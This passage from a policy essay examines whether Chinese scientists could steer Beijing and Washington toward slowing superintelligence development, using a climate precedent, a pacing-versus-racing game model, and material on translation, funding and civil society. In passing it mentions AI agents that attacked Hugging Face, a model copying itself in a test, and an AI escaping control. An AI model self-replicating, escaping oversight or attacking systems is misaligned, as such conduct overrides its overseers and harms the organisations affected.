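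Chinese scientists thus seem to have persuaded leaders where foreign pressure had failed, by showing them what climate change would do to China. But China's diplomacy changed slowly. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that poor ones should put development before everything else. In September 2025, Xi promised the UN that China would cut emissions by 7% to 10% by 2035. The same week, Trump told the UN that climate change was a con job, as Gittings (2025) recounts in *Existential Risk*.

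Researchers could try the same approach with AI. Chinese regulators and laboratories could jointly assess what a runaway agent would do to the country's power grid, hospitals and banks. Chan points out that officials don't need to believe AGI is imminent to worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons or an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

But the climate scientists could measure droughts that had already happened. An assessment of unstoppable AI would have to rely on laboratory tests, forecasts and smaller accidents, most of them abroad, so an official who wanted to ignore it could easily do so.

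Clean technology also served China's economic interests. China imports more oil and gas than any other country, and wind and solar power made it less dependent on foreign energy while giving it an export industry. Chan replies that energy security can't be the whole explanation, because China is also trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. This is a fair point, but solar panels still bring in export income, which a delay in training a model would not. The precedent makes it plausible that Beijing would pay for tests, monitoring and emergency plans. It gives much less reason to expect Beijing to agree to pacing, the deliberate slowing of the most advanced systems, which might leave Chinese companies further behind.

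The timetable is the worst part of the comparison. Twenty-three years passed between the founding of the climate panel and the 2011 plan, while Zhipu gave itself two years for a plan that includes complete self-training. A country that acts only after an AI has escaped may not get another chance, whereas cutting emissions late can still limit the damage.

### What Washington believes about Beijing

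American officials may be easier to influence than Chinese ones, because many Americans hold their beliefs about China rather loosely. Thompson writes that highly intelligent people in the AI industry repeatedly told him they were not experts on China, then defended an American strategy that depends on China refusing to slow down. Trump seems surer of himself. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter essay from a Washington think tank, that Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

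A few well-placed people have shaped American policy on Chinese AI before. Transformer, citing Wired, traces the chip controls of October 2022 to several people whose careers overlapped at one Washington research centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Chinese scientists might therefore need to convince only a few dozen specialists. But Matheny and his colleagues were American officials, and a visiting professor from Tsinghua won't take part in the decisions such officials make.

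A small model shows how convincing a Chinese warning would have to be. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each country can pace or race, and the United States values the four outcomes as follows:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both pace, but pacing alone is the worst result. Let *p* be the probability, in American eyes, that China will pace. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good when

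4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* ≥ 2/3

Suppose American officials start out thinking there is a 40% chance that China is willing. Those are odds of 2 to 3, and they need odds of 2 to 1, which are three times as high. Under Bayes' rule, they should multiply their old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the new evidence is if China is willing than if it is not. So a warning from leading Chinese scientists would change American policy only if a willing China were at least three times as likely to produce it as an unwilling one. If a willing China would produce such a warning 90% of the time, the warning would be strong enough only if an unwilling China would produce it at most 30% of the time.

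### Why a permitted warning is a weak signal

State control of speech makes that ratio hard to reach, because even an unwilling Beijing has reasons to let its scientists warn about superintelligence. Such warnings do it no harm, make China look responsible, and might encourage Americans who want their own companies to stop. Suppose an unwilling China would allow the warning 60% of the time. The ratio is then only 1.5, which raises the odds that China is willing from 2:3 to even. Officials would then put the chance at 50% and keep racing.

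Several warnings are stronger evidence than one if they are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Three warnings with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which is enough. But if the same officials decide what all three scientists may say, the second and third warnings add very little. A list of twenty Chinese signatures may then count for little more than one. An American official can learn more from the disagreements among twenty scientists whose statements no one controls, even if some of them are cranks.

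Although the state controls what is published in China, a statement can still be informative if the authorities would normally find it hard to tolerate. They can easily tolerate a professor who says that superintelligence might destroy humanity, particularly when the most advanced laboratories are American, but would find it harder to tolerate one who said that a named Chinese company was building something it couldn't control and should stop. If People's Daily printed that, Washington would have much better reason to think that something had changed in China.

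The best evidence of China's willingness would be an action that an unwilling government would be very reluctant to take. Beijing could hold back a model that had copied itself in a test, or let foreign evaluators watch a training run. Suppose there were a 60% chance that a willing China would do one of these things and a 10% chance that an unwilling China would. Seeing it happen would then raise the American estimate that China is willing to 80%, well above the two-thirds that pacing requires. Scientists can't order either step, but they can design the test and explain the result to their foreign colleagues.

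Personal courage, by contrast, is evidence only of the speaker's sincerity. Lao Dongyan, the law professor whose social media account the authorities suspended, proved that she meant what she said, but revealed nothing encouraging about the government. If a scientist were similarly punished for warning about superintelligence, he would seem more sincere, but it would be harder to believe that Beijing was willing to act on his warning.

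The model's result depends on how much people value racing. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world permanently might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Racing would then be the better choice however sure they were that China would pace, and no Chinese warning could change their mind. But if officials come to believe that racing endangers everyone, the three outcomes in which somebody races all lose value. If each loses one point, the probability that China will pace needs to be only one half for pacing to be worthwhile. Even the weak warning, with its ratio of 1.5, would then be just enough. So a Chinese scientist who makes Americans more afraid of superintelligence itself can help as much as one who makes them trust Beijing.

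China also has to make this calculation about the United States, whose president has promised not to slow AI development. If Chinese leaders share these values and think the chance that the United States will slow down is below two-thirds, they will race even though they would prefer a joint slowdown. An American who understands this should doubt even a sincere Chinese warning.

### Has a Chinese idea caught on in English?

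The best candidate for a Chinese contribution to the global debate is the idea that AI safety is a "global public good", something that benefits every country no matter who pays for it. Xue Lan led the drafting of a 2024 report on this theme, published by several Chinese institutions. The phrase appeared that September in the scientists' Venice statement, which Xue signed, and later in an Oxford University paper whose co-authors included people who work closely with him. ChinaTalk's anonymous writer thinks the idea may have influenced Xi, who described AI as a potential "international public good" in April 2025.

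Xi changed the idea, however. Xue meant that reducing the dangers of AI helps everybody, whereas Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a passage about helping poorer countries adopt it. Xi also said "international" (国际) where Xue had said "global" (全球), a distinction that the state news agency Xinhua dropped in its English report. Some nations can share a good without making it available to all, so the sceptical reading is that China was offering its partners a deal.

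The concept of global public goods also did not begin in China. Economists elsewhere had written about it for decades, mostly in connection with disease and the climate. Xue helped apply the familiar term to a new problem, and a group of prominent scientists accepted it. That is influence, but it doesn't show Chinese thought changing how foreigners understand superintelligence. Zhao Tingyang's *tianxia* might change that understanding, but his ideas have reached English readers mainly through translators and specialists on China.

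When Trump recently replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", China's Foreign Ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao criticised the new term in a Chinese policy journal, arguing that it would not solve AI's economic problems. He wrote that enormous spending on AI had raised productivity mainly among software developers and data-centre operators, and that current models could manage only explicit, repetitive work.

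Jiang offers a real alternative to the American argument because he puts the question of whether AI is useful enough ahead of whether it is too powerful. But his claim about repetitive work is hard to reconcile with agents that planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face. He also takes his main concepts from Western thinkers. American economists discussed the productivity paradox in the 1980s, when computers failed to raise output, and Polanyi's paradox is named after a Hungarian-British philosopher who observed that people know more than they can put into words.

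China may have had more influence through its products. Fu Ying, the former diplomat, argued in a February 2025 article that open models can be safer than closed ones because outsiders can find their faults. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing very powerful models openly could be catastrophic. A case from July 2026 supports her side. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, NDTV reports. Western programmers have long made the same case for open software, so here too Chinese participants strengthened an existing argument. The example also concerns defence against an attack, so it is weak evidence on whether a superintelligence would be safe to release openly.

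### Western warnings in Chinese

Ideas move into Chinese much more easily. In 2021 Huang Tiejun endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under human control. Since then technology journalists have brought many foreign ideas to Chinese readers, usually without an organised project. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese articles on Amodei's January essay had more than a million readers in total, as did those on *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superintelligence. On Zhihu alone, discussions of the essay had almost 280,000 views and discussions of *AI 2027* had nearly 200,000. This might affect policy because, according to Matt Sheehan's research, Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers digest foreign debates and pass what they learn to regulators.

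The translators leave out references to China. A Chinese headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities" in its translation of Amodei's essay. The WeChat account AI Era published a timeline of *AI 2027* without any of the events that involve China. This omission is damaging because the race between the two countries is a large part of why companies in that scenario press on with dangerous systems. A reader who never hears about the race learns that AI could escape control but misses the best argument for an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

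Calvin Duff, the British diplomat who did the research for AI Frontiers, concludes that organisers of unofficial dialogues can skip the introductory lessons, at least with Chinese participants who follow technology. They could spend the time discussing inspections or what each side would do after an accident. Western participants probably need the introduction more. Nobody has found a comparable English-language audience for Chinese writing on superintelligence.

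Even Chinese institutions that address foreigners say slightly different things in English and Chinese. Singer and colleagues noticed that CnAISDA puts "safety" before "development" in its English name and reverses the order in Chinese. Its website seemed to exist only in English, which suggests that the association wasn't trying to persuade the Chinese public.

### No money and few jobs

A young Chinese person who worries about superintelligence will struggle to make a living working on it. A second ChinaTalk essay, on the funding of Chinese AI safety, describes talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on the problem full-time but had no options beyond a poorly funded PhD track and a handful of positions. In San Francisco, Washington or London, people with the same concern can build very well-paid careers.

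Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires, and one or two enthusiasts among them could pay for a sizeable field, but the law discourages them from doing so independently. The Charity Law of 2016 gave charities a clearer legal status, but Article 4 requires them to work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private donors to help with schools, hospitals and poverty, not to set their own political agenda. A foundation that paid researchers to argue for slowing a national priority would be setting such an agenda.

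A separate law from the same year requires overseas non-profits to register an office in China or find an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits that had received 80% to 90% of their money from abroad came to raise the same share at home. American philanthropists who care about AI risk therefore can't simply fund a Chinese counterpart to the groups they support in California.

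Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. According to an estimate in ChinaTalk, Western donors spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety. If Chinese donors devoted the same share of their giving to it, they would provide about $9 million to $23 million. They would probably give less, because individuals supply only 22% of Chinese donations and companies 77%, while individuals supply 67% in the United States. A rich individual can back an eccentric cause for years, but a company has to consider its regulators and customers.

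The state pays for most of the safety work instead, through bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of that work is very good, and the Shanghai laboratory accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI. But the laboratory also builds large models, so safety research competes with model development for money and staff. CnAISDA had no visible budget or staff of its own when Singer and colleagues studied it. The British institute it resembles started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees.

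State funding probably matters most for new ideas. When the ChinaTalk writer became interested in AI safety in 2019, much of what now seems fairly ordinary sounded like science fiction. Western researchers could work on it because a small non-profit would pay them before any government took an interest. Chinese researchers usually need an institution to approve the question first, and they get less of the criticism that improves an argument. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo broadly sensible but somewhat vague, as though nobody had made them defend the details.

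### Nobody to press the point

Even a scholar with money and a good argument would have few allies in China because, as Yaqiu Wang describes in Lawfare, the country lacks independent pressure groups. A Chinese scientist who fails to convince officials can mostly just try to convince them again. In the United States, a scientist who fails to convince the White House can testify for a parent who is suing an AI company, join a campaign against a data centre or help a senator draft a bill.

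Wang expects American delegates to bring a noisy domestic argument to any talks on AI, and Chinese delegates to bring a single agreed position. If Washington treats that position as covering everything Chinese people worry about, Wang argues, it will strengthen the system that keeps their other worries quiet. Scholars in the official dialogues have the same problem on a smaller scale, since foreigners may assume they speak for the Chinese public, whose views nobody has asked for.

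A government without organised opposition can act quickly once its leaders are convinced, which partly makes up for the lack of pressure. Beijing has moved fast against chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. But it can drop a policy just as quickly, and no court or newspaper will stop it, which should worry Americans considering whether to rely on a Chinese promise.

Company heads, already cautious after Jack Ma's disappearance, have a more recent reason to avoid trouble. Wang reports that the authorities stopped executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, then blocked the sale.

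Scholars who do travel are best able to explain China and the United States to each other, but both countries increasingly distrust them. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's members, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research, and American officials fear that technical cooperation on safety would also improve Chinese military systems. In China, foreign experience has become a liability, particularly for anyone who wants to work for the government. The chairwoman of Gree Electric, a large appliance maker, said she refuses to hire people who studied abroad because there are "spies among them".

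### How far could they get?

Optimists can point out that some foreign ideas have already spread quickly in China. In May 2024 AI companies meeting in Seoul promised to set thresholds at which they would act to reduce severe risks, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. By December, seventeen companies had signed a Chinese pledge. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, and China had a counterpart fifteen months later. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety can cross political borders without a treaty when they fit a country's own interests. MIRI lists official statements about human control going back to 2023, and jacquesthibs has since reported the *Qiushi* article on human survival. Yao has told an audience in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", and he still has Xi's public praise,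 while American scientists with similar views have much less reason to think their president admires them.

Sceptics answer that Beijing has adopted the parts that require little sacrifice. CnAISDA has the name of a safety institute but does not test models itself. In his July 2026 speech, Xi asked for human control but also called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept", which Mint reads as an attack on American chip controls. Chan hopes that AI will follow the climate precedent but sees little reason for China to agree to a slowdown now. Lee notes that neither side agreed to slow anything when the two presidents had the chance to discuss these issues in September.

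The sceptics are right about the pace of AI development. No Chinese scholar has yet persuaded Beijing to give up an AI capability it wanted, and no public warning has changed what Washington expects Beijing to do. The optimists have better evidence on testing, monitoring and accident planning, which Beijing can adopt without falling behind. Chinese scientists are also more likely to succeed in these areas because they already run the laboratories that would do the tests.
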